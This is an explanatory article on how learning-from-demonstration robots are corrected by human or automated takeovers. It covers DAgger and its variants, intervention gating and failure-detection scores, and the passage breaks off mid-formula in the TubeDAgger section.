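# Human intervention and takeover rules for robots that learn from demonstration

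## Why does a robot trained on demonstrations still need a person to step in?

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a person performs a task repeatedly, usually by steering the robot, and a program learns to reproduce the person's actions. Engineers use the method for tasks that are easy to show but hard to write down as rules, such as folding laundry or gripping a wet cup firmly enough. A robot trained this way will eventually meet a situation that nobody demonstrated. One remedy is to have a person watch the robot and take control when things go wrong, then train the robot on what the person did. This requires rules about who decides when control changes hands, how long the person keeps it, and what the robot learns from the intervention.

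The robotics company Physical Intelligence wrote in *π*0.6* (2025) that with demonstrations alone, it is not hard to make a robot succeed half of the time, but very hard to make it succeed every time. This difficulty comes from how robots learn by copying.

### Learning by copying

The *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, such as where the arm and the cup are and whether the cup is wet. The robot's sensors capture part of the state, mostly as camera images and joint positions. An *action* is the next command to the motors, such as a small movement of the gripper. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns sensor readings into the next action. To record a demonstration, a teacher usually drives the robot by teleoperation, using a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm, while a computer stores each set of sensor readings with the action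 the teacher chose.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from these recordings. It uses supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to label photographs, to fit a policy that predicts the teacher's action from the observation. Training makes the teacher's recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. In the usual form, set out in *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), it does this by minimising the average of −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action a in situation s.

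Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Engineers typically start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot recordings. Physical Intelligence's π0.6, for instance, combines a 5-billion-parameter vision-language model with a component that generates movements. A VLA trained only on demonstrations has the same weakness as a small policy.

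### How small errors compound

A robot's actions change what its cameras see next, so its errors can build on each other in a way that a photo-labelling program's do not. If the gripper closes a centimetre off, the next image differs slightly from anything in the recorded demonstrations, so the policy's next action is a little worse and the arm drifts further from what the teacher showed. Researchers call this compounding error.

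*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car trained on recordings of human drivers. In the recordings, a driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later, so a policy that receives its own last action as an input learns to repeat it. Repeating the last action almost always matches the recordings, but on the road, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the policy's next input, and the car keeps braking.

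How accurately a policy copies recorded demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to how well it controls a robot. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a cloned drone policy chose the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0% of 5,000 frames held back from training, but completed none of its 60 missions. It crashed in just over half and ran out of time in the rest. Gao and colleagues cite a similar mismatch for robot arms. Across six trained versions of a policy, accuracy in copying demonstrated actions correlated only weakly with success on the real robot (r = 0.308 on average), while success in a closely matched simulation correlated strongly (r = 0.924).

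How bad can it get? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a ceiling from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

J(robot) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of one run, with a cost between 0 and 1 at every step. T is the number of steps in the task. ε (epsilon) is the policy's error rate, the probability that it picks a different action from the teacher's, measured on the states the teacher visits. T is squared because a longer task has more steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and more steps after each mistake in which things can stay wrong.

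A policy that errs on 1% of steps would make 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average in a 100-step task if each error stayed isolated. If errors can lead to more errors, the upper bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, or one at every step. Many tasks will fall between the two. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and each output depends on the one before, so a wrong output makes the following ones wrong until a second error cancels the first. For T steps and an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, or about 28.7 in a 100-step task with a 1% error rate.

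### The DAgger loop

If the trouble comes from states that the teacher never visited, the teacher can supply answers for those states too. Ross and colleagues built their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), on this idea. It runs in a loop:

1. The teacher performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task with its current policy and ends up in whatever states its own errors lead to.
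3. For each of those states, the teacher supplies the action that the teacher would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the general version, at every time step of step 2 in round i, the robot executes the teacher's action with probability βᵢ (beta) and its own with probability 1 − βᵢ. The first round normally uses β = 1, which is pure demonstration, and β then shrinks, for instance by half each round. Early policies make mistakes that lead to states a better policy would never reach, and executing some of the teacher's actions keeps the run closer to useful states. The mathematical guarantee requires the average of β over all rounds to go to zero.

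Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human player demonstrated steering on a floating track, where a bad error makes the kart fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the player's laps all looked alike and contained almost no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped from a good distance, so its training data had no examples of getting away from a wall. Under DAgger, the policy generated those examples by getting stuck, and policies trained in later rounds learned to escape.

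### The price of one wrong action

A policy with error rate ε on the states that *it* reaches has a different ceiling:

J(robot) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

After enough rounds, DAgger achieves this up to a constant, provided some policy can achieve a low ε on the states the robot visits. Gao and colleagues point out that the existence of such a policy is an assumption, and that the bound does not guarantee performance with limited data.

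The new symbol, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the teacher act. Then u is an upper limit on Q(s, a) minus Q(s, teacher's action), over all actions and all states the robot reaches. We can also read u as the most that taking over one action too late can add to the total cost.

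Suppose the gripper stops slightly to the left of a cup. If the teacher needs one extra step to correct it, u is about 1, and the ceiling for the 100-step task falls from 100 to 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the correction takes five steps, the ceiling is 5. But if the gripper has pushed the cup off the table, no later action helps and every remaining step counts as a failure. Then u can approach T, and the ceiling returns to 100, the same as for behaviour cloning. Spencer and colleagues construct three toy problems with this pattern. When recovery takes k steps, DAgger's extra cost grows with kTε, but when recovery is impossible, every method they consider can reach T²ε. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that u is often very large when safety is at stake, because one wrong action can mean failure.

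When a single error is enough to fail a task, a policy with a low error rate can still fail often. A policy that errs independently on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps, so it would fail 63% of 100-step runs, however it was trained.

The timing of a takeover matters most near states the robot cannot recover from. A teacher who reacts late to a reversible mistake loses a few seconds, but when something could fall off the table, the teacher has to step in before the robot makes the wrong move. The danger is often concentrated in short parts of a task. *BEE* (2026), a method for training vision-language-action models (VLAs) with human corrections, starts from the observation that long tasks depend on a few phases in which millimetre errors undo all earlier progress.

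Later theory has made the case for DAgger less clear-cut. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, in the worst case, asking the teacher about new states cannot improve on behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the error of cloning with log loss grows only linearly with task length, provided that the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, one policy is used for all time steps, and the learner's set of possible policies includes the teacher's. Without further assumptions, asking the teacher during training cannot do better. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, the gap between learner and teacher did not widen as the task got longer.

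The condition about the teacher's own policy is the hard one to meet when the teachers are people. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, note that human teachers inevitably draw on memory and other unrecorded information, while most policies see only the last one or two camera frames, so some copying error remains no matter how many demonstrations engineers collect. Spencer and colleagues argue that if the teacher also never visits some states the robot can reach, quadratic growth is unavoidable without further access to the teacher. Foster and colleagues themselves expect live teaching to help in practice and consider current theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain why.

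Experiments by Zeng and colleagues suggest that compounding error is only part of the problem. They studied action chunking, in which a policy predicts a series of actions and carries out the first part, sometimes for up to a second, before it takes in new observations. Many engineers believed that chunking helps because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, the best length of time to act without new observations changed far less when the researchers added measures against compounding error, including corrective data, than when they switched to a teacher whose actions depended only on the present state. Policies with a long enough memory did best when they reacted to new observations at every step. Some failures that look like compounding error may therefore need a policy with more memory, and corrections alone might not fix them.

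### Why the loop suits software better than people

DAgger requires a teacher who can name the right action in any state while the learner is driving. The planning program in the Mario experiment could do this because it had full access to the game's internal state. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why people find it difficult. With β at zero, the person's commands never reach the motors, so turning the wheel has no effect on the car, and people need that feedback to steer well. With β above zero, control switches between person and robot from moment to moment, which feels like a lag in the controls and can lead people to overcorrect. Either way, a half-trained policy has full or partial control of a real machine.

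In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiment, the person's share of control started at 85% and fell with each round, and DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that perceived lag made the person steer worse, which degraded the training data, but they did not test this separately.

In an intervention, as in Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger, the person takes over for a whole stretch, drives normally, and gives control back, so control doesn't switch at random. The robot's errors still determine where the correction starts, so the recordings cover the kind of state that ordinary demonstrations miss. Physical Intelligence collects corrections for its VLA this way, with an operator who lets the best current policy run and takes over by teleoperation when it makes a mistake.

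### Three meanings of "unsafe"

Someone or something has to judge when human control should begin. Researchers often describe this as the moment the robot enters an "unsafe" state, but they use the word for three different conditions. The state may be physically dangerous, so that the robot is likely to hurt someone or break something. It may be unfamiliar, meaning far from anything in the training data. Or the robot may be unlikely to succeed from there.

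Engineers often gauge how unfamiliar a situation is with an ensemble, a group of policies trained on different random samples of the same recordings. The policies mostly agree in situations similar to many of the recordings, but their outputs diverge far from the recordings, where there is little data to constrain them. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measures novelty by calculating the variance of each component of the action across the ensemble and averaging these variances.

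Unfamiliar states are often harmless. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), recent policies can often handle brief, mild novelty, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause compounding errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also warns against equating novelty with failure. Familiar states can also be risky. Hoque and colleagues describe "bottlenecks", such as bringing a spoon close to a person's mouth, which can occur in every demonstration and still leave almost no room for error.

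To estimate the chance of success, engineers train a value function, a model that predicts how well things will turn out from a given situation. Physical Intelligence compares this to estimating the probability of winning from a chess position. Its value function predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete. Hoque and colleagues estimate the probability of reaching the goal, with later successes counting for less, and define risk as one minus that estimate.

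Most methods measure novelty or risk to decide when a person should take over, but neither is the same as physical danger. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts household robot runs into safe successes, safe failures, unsafe successes and unsafe failures. A run in which an object slips out of the gripper but lands in the right place is an unsafe success. The failures in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) were often safe. The robot touched nothing it should not have, but it ran out of time or got its arm into a position it could not continue from.

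Robots often complete a task but break a safety limit along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs in simulation. The fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still broke a safety limit in 18–28% of runs, and in kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke one. The limits are strict. Pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, so many of these violations would do no damage in a real kitchen. Others would, such as sweeping a salt shaker off the counter on the way to the goal. An accurate estimate of the chance of success could stay high throughout such a run, so a robot that relied on it alone would not ask for help.

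## Who decides when the person takes over?

In human-gated control, the teacher decides when to take over and when to give control back. The teacher might take over when the robot arm is about to sweep a salt shaker off the counter, for example. In robot-gated control, the robot's software detects a problem and asks the teacher to intervene. In mixed control, either the teacher or the robot can start an intervention.

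Human gating takes a lot of attention because the teacher has to watch every run, predict where the robot's movements are leading, act in time and judge when the robot can safely continue. With robot gating, the teacher can do other work between requests for help, but has to respond to each request, work out quickly what has gone wrong, and rely on the robot to ask when it should. Under mixed control, the teacher can stop watching only if they accept that the robot will not report some errors.

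### Requests and corrections in early work

An early mixed system was Confidence-Based Autonomy, which Chernova and Veloso presented in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009). Its policy is a classifier that picks one of a few possible actions and gives a confidence score for its choice. Before each action, the robot runs two checks:

- **Is the state familiar?** The program measures the distance from the current state to the most similar demonstrated one. The limit is three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.
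- **Is the choice clear?** The program compares the confidence score with a threshold. To set it, the program holds back some demonstrations, finds the ones that the classifier gets wrong, and averages their confidence scores. It does this separately for each boundary that the classifier has learned between actions.

The first check is needed because a classifier can be confident about states far from any demonstration. If the demonstrations form a ring, for instance, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle. The second check catches states where the teacher has demonstrated different actions at different times.

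If either check fails, the robot pauses and asks for a demonstration. It keeps reading its sensors while it waits, and resumes on its own if the situation changes and both checks pass. The teacher can also correct an action that the robot has already started. The program pairs the correction with the earlier state in which the robot chose that action. For example, if a car has driven too close behind another, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes.

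Chernova and Veloso compared five methods of choosing demonstrations in a highway simulator. One of them was the only teacher. The learner's car drove at 60 mph through traffic moving at 20–40 mph and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. All five methods started with the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of driving.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Share of time the final policy spent in contact with another car |
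|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trying to anticipate what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, with several automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot requests and teacher corrections | 703 | 0% |

The robot with automatic thresholds needed the fewest demonstrations, but it still touched other cars' bumpers when it changed lanes too close to them. It had stopped asking for help by then because it was highly confident even when it was wrong. Only the two versions with teacher corrections got rid of the collisions.

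Corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the mixed version, but the car had more collisions during training (278 compared with 188). The teacher also had to pay full attention throughout, and the researchers slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could make accurate corrections.

In the mixed version, the robot requested 83% of the demonstrations, mostly in the first few minutes. Corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations, so the teacher's monitoring mattered most near the end, when the robot rarely made requests.

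*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) also separates methods in which the learner asks a teacher for advice from those in which the teacher steps in. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from a reward signal. García and Fernández argue that risk should be detected automatically because a teacher has no rule for the best time to help. They write that a teacher may intervene in one situation but not in a very similar one, or may change their mind during training about what is risky.

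The survey gives examples of problems with automatic detection. In one early method, a learner asked for advice when the estimated values of all its possible actions were close together. In a maze, those values are nearly always close, so their closeness is a poor sign that the learner needs help. Many methods also judge only the current state, which may not look risky until it is too late. García and Fernández changed one of their methods for this reason. At first, the learner turned to its teacher only when it was more than a fixed distance from any familiar state. In the later version, the probability of following the teacher's advice rose gradually as the learner approached that limit.

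### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues instead left the decision entirely to the teacher. They objected to Confidence-Based Autonomy because the robot's requests can bring back the frequent switching that makes ordinary DAgger hard for people.

HG-DAgger starts from a *permitted set* P, which contains all the states that the teacher considers safe. Nobody has to write this set down, because the teacher's decisions to take over reveal it. A gate g has the value 0 while the state x is in P and 1 when it is outside. The combined system then follows the rule

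π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where π_H is the teacher's policy and π_N is the robot's. The robot acts on its sensor readings o, while the teacher responds to the full state x. When g is 1, only the teacher's action reaches the motors.

In each training round, the robot drives until the teacher judges that it has left the permitted set. The teacher then takes over, steers back to a safe and stable state, and returns control. The program records the teacher's actions only during these recoveries and, as in DAgger, adds them to the earlier data before training the next policy.

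The teacher's takeovers also set a threshold for the robot's *doubt*. Like novelty in ThriftyDAgger, doubt is computed from the variance of each action component across an ensemble, but it is the square root of the sum of the squared variances rather than their average. The program logs the doubt each time the teacher takes over, and the threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log. Kelly and colleagues use only these late entries because they come from the policies most similar to the final one.

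All states with doubt at or below τ form the *estimated* permitted set. Kelly and colleagues used this set to predict where the finished policy would be reliable, and suggested that a later system could switch to a more cautious controller when doubt rises above τ. HG-DAgger does not use the set to decide who drives during training. Because τ is an average of the doubt values logged at takeovers, the teacher made some of those takeovers at a doubt below τ, unless all the values are equal. The states where this happened fall inside the estimated set and so count as safe.

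#### The driving tests

Kelly and colleagues trained an initial policy to weave between stationary cars, spaced roughly 30 metres apart, on a two-lane road. They used 10,000 labels, each one an action by the human driver. They then improved the policy with HG-DAgger, DAgger or more behaviour cloning over five rounds of 2,000 labels each. The last HG-DAgger round produced fewer labels because the driver no longer needed to intervene often enough to reach 2,000.

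In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. To test the doubt threshold, the researchers started the trained policy from positions inside and outside the estimated permitted set. They limited all starts to moderate speeds and angles so that the policy would have a chance of recovering from those outside the set. The policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started inside the set and 7.5, about 12 times as many, when it started outside. When it started outside, it also left the road about 20 times as often and stayed off it more than twice as long.

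Across 40 random arrangements of obstacles, the threshold τ was also close to the best possible value for separating free space from obstacles and the area off the road. But a moderately higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one marked too much of the road as dangerous.

The researchers then used a real car on a test route with simulated obstacles. The teacher could take over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and give control back with a button. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. On five obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger and behaviour cloning each had one collision, but DAgger left the road once and behaviour cloning left it six times.

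Kelly and colleagues consider this sample too small to support any conclusion. Their published rates imply that each rival drove only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would complete more than a third of one-kilometre drives without a collision.

According to the paper, the method does not suit settings in which the teacher cannot quickly identify and react to danger. In the car, a second person was there to watch for danger and respond.

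Other researchers built human-gated systems in the same year. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues let a person override a simulated drone by holding down a joystick trigger. Training on both demonstrations and interventions made the drone land more reliably than training on demonstrations alone, and took 32% less data on average. In *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (2018), Bi, Xiao and colleagues trained a small robot car to drive among people on a university campus. The operator had to step in at the first signs of a mistake, because an untrained policy could endanger pedestrians.

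### Constant watching or missed dangers

The case for human gating is that people can use knowledge the robot does not have. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator. In the first, the car in front turned sharply to the right and the person judged that an intervention was necessary, but the variance across the robot's ensemble stayed below the threshold for requesting help. In the second, the robot had become good enough to handle a curve on its own, so the person left it alone, but the variance was high enough to trigger a request.

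Missing a needed request for help is more dangerous than making a request at the wrong time. The models in an ensemble learn from the same recordings, so they can all predict the same wrong action. The variance is then low, and the robot continues without alerting the teacher. A request at the wrong time shows the teacher that the threshold needs changing, but the teacher may discover a missed request only through an accident.

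Cai and colleagues tried to fix this by learning from the teacher's own decisions. Their method, AIM, begins with one or two human-gated runs. It then trains a model to assign a score of −1 to the teacher's actions and +1 to robot actions that differ from them by more than a set amount. The model also learns to raise the score shortly before such a disagreement, so the robot can request help before it makes the mistake. The robot then requests help whenever its score is in roughly the top 5% of scores from its own driving. It takes back control once its proposed action is close enough to the teacher's.

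With 2,000 steps of teacher effort, the AIM policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger, a robot-gated method that uses novelty and risk. But the result depends heavily on how the researchers counted effort. They counted every HG-DAgger step, because the teacher was always watching, but only the AIM steps on which the teacher was in control. The AIM car therefore drove about 7,700 steps, most of them with nobody watching, while the HG-DAgger car drove 2,000. The AIM teacher also controlled the car for about 1,900 steps, twice as many as the HG-DAgger teacher.

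This way of counting is fair if watching is as demanding for a person as driving, and if a crash that nobody is watching does no harm. The second condition holds in a simulator. The experiment could not test the first because all the teachers were trained neural networks, which do not get tired or distracted and do not need time to understand the situation when the robot suddenly calls for help.

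Robot gating also assumes that the robot can wait. Chernova and Veloso state this assumption, and their simulator stopped whenever the car asked for help. A robot arm above a table can usually hold still for half a minute, but a real car at 60 mph cannot. When a robot can pause, the benefit can be large. Chernova and Veloso relied on robot requests to teach several robots at once, since a robot that stops when uncertain can wait for a teacher who is busy elsewhere.

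When a robot is doing useful work, a missed request for help can make the job fail. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) chose human gating for their system Sirius because they wanted to guarantee that tasks succeeded and that people could trust the robot in deployment. The operator and robot together completed every task, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. But the operator had to watch constantly, and Liu and colleagues suggested automatic error detection to reduce that burden.

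Some later systems detect problems automatically. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, which uses the operator's past interventions to train software that detects anomalies while the robots work. *ARMADA* (2025) combines failure detection with a control system that lets people help several robots. Over two rounds of further training, its human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA started with a higher rate and so had more room to improve.

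A lower intervention rate is an improvement only if the robot still gets the help it needs. A detector that missed half of all failures would also lower the rate. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or stop it from finishing its task.

### Handing the decision to a learned agent

In the systems above, a person still supplies the corrections even when the robot decides to ask. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automate that part too. Their system trains a robot arm by reinforcement learning, and a separate learned program, the intervention agent, chooses who controls the arm. It has three options:

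- **The policy being trained** continues on its own for a limited time.
- **Trajectory correction** steers the gripper back towards a point on a successful demonstration.
- **CodePolicy** carries out a structured plan for the task, using estimated object positions and basic steps such as moving, gripping and holding.

Each option runs until it finishes, reaches a time limit or triggers a safety stop, and the agent then chooses again. It estimates how much future reward each available option will bring. Calling either kind of automated help incurs a penalty, as does running any option for a long time. These penalties give the agent a reason to return control to the policy once the policy can work without help. A person can override all three options at any time.

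The system sets aside periods in which the policy must act without automated help, because an agent that always picked the most reliable helper would never detect that the policy had improved. During each period, the system measures how far the gripper advances along the demonstrated path and how far it strays. The periods get longer after several good results in a row and shorter if the gripper strays too far or a person has to step in. The system also stores corrections from the two automated helpers and from people alongside the original demonstrations for use in training.

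Lin and colleagues tested the system with a real robot arm on five tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They ran 60 trials per task after training. They compared the system with three others. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches and corrects throughout. AutoSERL bases its automatic help on a single demonstration. UniIntervene, an earlier version of the system, keeps its rule for stepping in fixed during training.

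| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The new system had the highest success rate on four tasks. On the whiteboard, it finished two trials out of 60 behind its predecessor.

Automated and human interventions together took up 56.04% of training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. The robot therefore did not need less help overall, but software made nearly all the corrections. As the policy improved in the ring task, its share of time in control rose from 36% to 91%, and its success rate, tested separately, rose from zero to 88%.

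The agent's choice of helper affected success, but having a helper that could do the task mattered far more. When Lin and colleagues replaced the agent's choices with random ones at fixed probabilities, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. When they removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks. For instance, when the gripper closed without catching the ring, AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path and continued without the ring, whereas CodePolicy could open the gripper, line it up again and retry. This kind of help requires a workable plan for each task and good estimates of where the objects are, which are easier to get for a ring on a bench than in an unfamiliar kitchen.

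People mostly had to take over early in training, when the policy was more likely to get into unsafe states. The 0.77% figure counts only the steps on which a person controlled the arm, not any time spent watching. In the ring task, training took 131 minutes and the person was in control for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. A person watching for unsafe movements doesn't know when those 24 seconds will come, so they have to stay ready.

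## How can a robot tell that it is nearing an unsafe state?

If software could warn of trouble a few seconds ahead, a person would not have to stay ready to intervene the whole time. Most warning systems calculate a score at every time step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They differ in what the score measures, so they miss different dangers.

### Distance from the training data

A robot can measure how far its current state is from the recorded ones. Chernova and Veloso's robot used the distance to the most similar demonstrated state. A k-nearest-neighbour score uses the k most similar states instead, so one odd recording affects the result less.

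SHIV, which Laskey, Staszak and colleagues introduced in 2016, draws a boundary around the training data with a support vector machine. In the standard one-class form, this gives each state s the score

g(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(sᵢ, s) − ρ

where k(sᵢ, s) is the similarity between s and the recorded state sᵢ, αᵢ is a learned weight for that recorded state, and ρ is a learned cut-off. States with negative scores lie outside the boundary. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (2018) used such a boundary to steer a robot back towards safe states, by choosing movements that raised the score. It also warned that the technique can struggle with camera images. A change of lighting alters nearly every pixel, while a cup that is a centimetre out of place alters only a few.

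Newer monitors therefore measure distance between a policy's internal features, the lists of numbers that it computes from images and instructions on the way to an action. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, record these features during successful runs and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score for a new feature vector z is its Mahalanobis distance:

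U(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A value 0.3 from the mean counts as 3 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.3 if it is 1.

Lyu and colleagues tested the score on 600 simulated runs of π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, and it reached an AUC of 0.92. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a real arm doing six tasks, the AUC was 0.91.

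The researchers also ran the arm near the edge of its workspace. Without the monitor, all 20 trials ended in a protective stop, a halt that the robot's safety system triggers independently of the policy. With the monitor, 4 of 20 did, and in the other 16 the monitor paused the arm before it entered the failure region. This is good evidence that the monitor can warn early of one kind of failure, which the researchers had set up deliberately.

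Like other measures of novelty, distance scores miss failures in familiar places and raise alarms about harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

EnsembleDAgger, which Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer published in 2019, estimates unfamiliarity by comparing several policies. Hoque and colleagues took ThriftyDAgger's novelty measure from it. For one component of the action, such as sideways movement, the variance across n policies is

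Var = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

where aᵢ is the output of policy i and ā is the average output.

Suppose five policies output 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10. Their average is 0.10 and their variance is 0.00004. In a less familiar situation, they output 0.30, −0.20, 0.05, 0.40 and −0.10. The average is still close, at 0.09, but the variance is about 0.052, roughly 1,300 times higher. A robot that carried out the average action would move almost identically in both cases, so an observer could not see the difference.

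The method fails when all the policies have learned the same mistake, as in the driving example from Cai and colleagues. It also takes more compute, since engineers have to train and run several policies. With a large VLA, they can instead sample several actions from one model, because many of these models choose actions partly at random.

*SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, sampled ten actions per step and used their total variance to detect failures. This method reached an average AUC of 0.71, both on tasks the researchers had used to develop their detectors and on new ones. Samples can also differ when nothing is wrong. If some demonstrations pass a cup on the left and others on the right, a policy may produce both movements, and either would work.

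### Predicted difference from the teacher

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in 2017, looks at the action itself. As Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) explain in *TubeDAgger*, it treats the robot as safe in state s when

‖π_robot(s) − π_teacher(s)‖₂ < τ

SafeDAgger compares the distance between the robot's proposed action and the teacher's with τ, the largest difference allowed. The robot cannot measure this distance while working alone, because the teacher isn't supplying actions. SafeDAgger therefore uses states for which both actions are available to train a classifier that predicts, from the state alone, whether the difference would exceed τ. The teacher keeps control whenever the classifier predicts that the difference would be too large.

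A classifier that predicts whether the robot's action differs from the teacher's by more than a threshold, τ, can catch a policy that has learned the wrong action in a familiar state, which a distance score would miss. But the harm a difference does depends on where the robot is. For example, a robot might be carrying a peg towards a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance, with τ set at 3 millimetres. Over the empty table, a movement that differs from the teacher's by 10 millimetres does no harm, but an accurate classifier would flag it. At the hole, a difference of 2 millimetres jams the peg, but an accurate classifier would let it pass. A smaller τ would catch the second error but raise many more alarms over the table.

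Hoque and colleagues raised this objection and tested SafeDAgger on a simulated task in which an arm threads a ring over a cylinder. During training, SafeDAgger called for help 3.9 times per successful run, compared with 1.5 times when the teacher decided when to step in. Its final policy succeeded in 24 of 100 tests, and behaviour cloning with a similar amount of teacher data did equally well.

Lyu and colleagues predict the size of the difference from the teacher's action instead of a yes or no. For each of ten candidate actions, their model estimates a limit that the difference should stay within 90% of the time. The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest estimate. This raised π0's success rate on a set of simulated object-handling tasks from 56% to 73%. On the real arm, the estimate was a weaker warning of failure than the distance score (AUC 0.76 versus 0.91). It can also penalise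 a good action because the teacher happened to do something else.

### Estimated chance of success

ThriftyDAgger's risk score gets around the problem of the peg by estimating where an action leads. Hoque and colleagues train a function Q(s, a) for the robot's own policy π, using states labelled by whether the task is complete. Unlike the Q in the DAgger bound, which measured cost with the teacher acting, this one measures the robot's success:

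- If s is a goal state, the training target for Q(s, a) is 1.
- Otherwise, the target is γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the next state and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1.

The second rule passes information about success backwards from the goal, one step at a time. The risk is then

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Risk depends on the number of steps left as well as on the chance of success. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 50 steps has Q = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 and a risk of about 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, even though nothing is wrong. With ten steps left, its risk is about 0.10.

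Suppose the robot is ten steps from the goal with the ring just above the cylinder, and half of its attempts from there end with the ring stuck. Q is about 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, so the risk is 0.55. Every demonstration passes through this point, so the ensemble's outputs may agree as closely as in the first example, with a variance of 0.00004, and novelty alone would then raise no alarm. In the experiment, the risk score picked out states in which the ring was wedged against the side of the cylinder. Removing either the novelty or the risk signal cut the trained policy's successes from 73 to 49 in 100 tests.

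The score has to change as the policy improves, so Hoque and colleagues update Q after every run with recordings from both the robot and the teacher. They trust Q only in states close to those recordings, so ThriftyDAgger calls for help based on risk only when the state is not novel enough to trigger a call by itself.

### A tube around the teacher's runs

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can get to over time. In TubeDAgger, Lemmel and colleagues apply it to the teacher before the robot starts learning. Their software runs the teacher from many slightly different starting states. For each time step t, it fits an ellipsoid around the states that the teacher reaches, with a target probability of 80% in their experiments. The series of ellipsoids forms a tube, and the robot's score is

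d_t = ‖A_t(s_t − c_t)‖ / r_t

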